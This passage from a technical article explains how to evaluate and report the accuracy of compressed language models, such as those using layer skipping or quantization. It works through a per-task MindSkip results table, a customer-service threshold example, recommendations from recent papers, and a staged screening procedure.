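| 0% | 79.5% | 81.1% |
| 10% | 59.5% | 68.7% |
| 20% | 72.1% | 43.9% |
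| 50% | 1.7% | 8.5% |

ARC-Challenge, which the model answered here with written reasoning, dropped by 25 points between 10% and 20%. GSM8K rose over that range, though some of the rise may be noise because each test had only 128 questions. It then fell almost to zero between 20% and 50%, but the four rows don't show where in that range the drop occurred.

Multiple-choice scores may stay high when chain-of-thought reasoning collapses. When Luo and colleagues increased the number of layers removed with LaCo from 4 to 8, the GSM8K score fell from 0.581 to 0.065, while the MMLU score fell only from 0.671 to 0.656. Developers should therefore use tasks that require written answers to test the compression level they want, the nearest milder level and the nearest stronger one. If reasoning collapses at the stronger level, the chosen level may leave little safety margin for harder problems or longer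 prompts.

Results from one model can't replace tests on another. FlexiDepth retained an average of 100.7% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's performance with 8 layers skipped. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* applied several skipping methods to the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and tested them on five sets of problems. The original model solved 51.1% of the problems in its best set, while MindSkip solved 14.2% of them and FlexiDepth 2.1%. The sampling settings may explain part of FlexiDepth's low score, but it still solved only 24.8% with five attempts per problem.

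### What the report should contain

The report should list every task separately, with the number of questions, both scores, the change in points and its uncertainty. Retention should accompany these figures, not replace them, because a percentage of a small score can mislead. For multiple-choice tasks, the report should also give retention of the score above chance. After the table, it should name the worst task and give the results for answer length, loops and speed. The average should come last, with its formula and a list of the tasks it covers, so that readers already know what it combines.

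This example report uses Luo and colleagues' scores for MindSkip with 8 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 32 layers skipped. They used lm-eval, with five worked examples in the prompt for MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and GSM8K, and none for HumanEval and CoQA.

| Task | Questions | Original | MindSkip | Change in points | Retention | Retention above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 67.3 | 60.2 | −7.1 ± 1.1 | 89% | 83% |
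| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.6 | 65.0 | −5.6 ± 1.3 | 92% | 88% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 74.4 | 64.6 | −9.8 ± 3.6 | 87% | 60% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 67.9 | 3.9 | −64.0 ± 2.7 | 6% | 6% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 29.9 | 2.4 | −27.5 ± 7.4 | 8% | 8% |
| CoQA | – | 78.4 | 62.0 | −16.4 | 79% | 79% |

- **Worst task:** GSM8K, where the model solved about 51 problems, down from about 896.
- **Answer length, loops and speed:** not in the published table.
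- **Average retention:** 60.2%, the sum of the six retentions divided by six. Above chance, it is 53.9%.

The ranges are 95% intervals that treat the two scores as independent. They are probably too wide, but narrowing them would require the result for every question. CoQA has no range because its answers can get partial credit, and the simple formula only works for answers marked right or wrong.

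Suppose that, before reading this table, the customer-service company set minimums of 75% for sorting messages, 75% for answering questions about documents, and 99.75% for refunds. MMLU, an imperfect stand-in for sorting, passes with 83% above chance, and CoQA passes with 79%. GSM8K, the stand-in for refunds, falls too far short for more testing to change the result.

The company can therefore test MindSkip on its own messages and documents, but shouldn't use it for refunds. Because the skipped layers are still in the model, the company could turn skipping off for refund requests. If the layers had been deleted, it would have to keep a second model. Da and colleagues' software already switches between full and reduced depth for individual requests, but it decides by load rather than subject, so the company would need a reliable way to recognize refund requests.

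If the company had used only the average, it would have rejected MindSkip even for the two uses it might handle, because 60.2% is below all three minimums.

### What recent papers recommend

This report is incomplete by Singh's five-part standard. It includes minimums, but no churn, paired test or results for individual questions. Developers can easily fix these omissions when they write the report themselves, because the answers to a few thousand questions take up only a few megabytes. Singh demonstrates this by reporting a single run comparing GPTQ and AWQ on GSM8K in two ways. The usual version gives the two scores and the gap between them. The fuller version adds the churn, and notes that the test used 1,000 questions when a 2-point margin needed 2,730.

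The standard covers evidence for a small loss, but it doesn't require developers to report answer length or speed, or to choose particular tasks. Ning and colleagues advise developers to pick a compression method by the abilities an application needs, not by a leaderboard average, and to report a benchmark's measures separately where a single score would hide a difference. For GSM8K, that means reporting both strict and flexible answer matching. Wen and colleagues' advice to test what a model can produce is narrower but more urgent, because a test suite that requires no written answers can't reveal the collapse.

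Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, study models trained or prompted to reason more briefly, not models with compressed weights, so only their reporting advice applies here. They compare each model with its own baseline under the same prompts, settings, grading and method of counting length, and they report absolute changes as well as a score that combines accuracy with length:

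E = (new accuracy / original accuracy)² × √(original length / new length)

An E of 1 means breaking even. They calculate E separately for each kind of ability, because a single average could hide a loss in one behind a gain in another. The raw figures are still necessary, because a model that lost half its accuracy but wrote only a sixteenth as much text would also score exactly 1.

Published papers vary in how well they report results. *What Layers When* (2025), which introduces a skipping method called GateSkip, reports likelihood and generation scores separately at several levels of saved computation. The separate scores exposed weak generation in an older method, FREE, whose generation average stayed at 11.9 while its likelihood scores were strong at every level. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), which studies layer merging, reports five zero-shot benchmarks in its main text and leaves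 code and open-ended writing to an appendix. It tests the compressed models with three random seeds but gives only one run for the originals, so readers can't see how much the baseline varies.

### A cheap first screen

Running every test on every version would take a lot of compute, much of it for long reasoning. The 7B reasoning model that Jing and colleagues tested used about 35 times as many thinking tokens on an AIME problem as on a GSM8K problem. At that rate, running 30 AIME problems once takes about ten times as many thinking tokens as running 100 GSM8K problems.

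Fortunately, a collapse is easy to detect. If the original model solves 68% of GSM8K and the compressed one solves half as many, the gap on 100 problems is about five times its standard error. Testing can therefore proceed in stages:

1. Run every version on 200 short sums, 100 GSM8K problems, 50 coding problems and 50 summaries, and read some of the answers. Reject any version that clearly misses a minimum.
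2. Run the survivors on the full set of tasks, including long reasoning, at neighbouring levels of compression.
3. Test the final candidate with enough questions for its margin, several samples per problem, real requests and realistic load.

MindSkip at 8 layers would fail the first stage for any use that needs maths, so there would be no need to run AIME. It would probably pass a screen made up only of multiple-choice questions, though such a screen would take even less compute because the model generates no text.

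The first stage is enough to reject a model but not to approve one. A version that scores the same as the original on 100 problems may still be several points less accurate, and 3-bit quantization can preserve accuracy on GSM8K while reducing it on competition maths. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) proposes BestRand, a method for shrinking benchmarks that needs little computation. But a subset that reproduces a full benchmark's average may contain few of the long problems on which compressed models fail. Sampling equal numbers of problems for which the original model wrote short, medium and long solutions guards against this.

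The later stages needn't be very expensive either. Da and colleagues' speed tests on three kinds of graphics card took about 75 hours of processor time and cost less than $100. Ning and colleagues' study was much larger, using more than 25,000 questions and 1,785 role-playing conversations to test over 35 compressed models. A developer with one model and three intended uses needs far less testing, provided that at least one test for each use has the model do the same kind of work.
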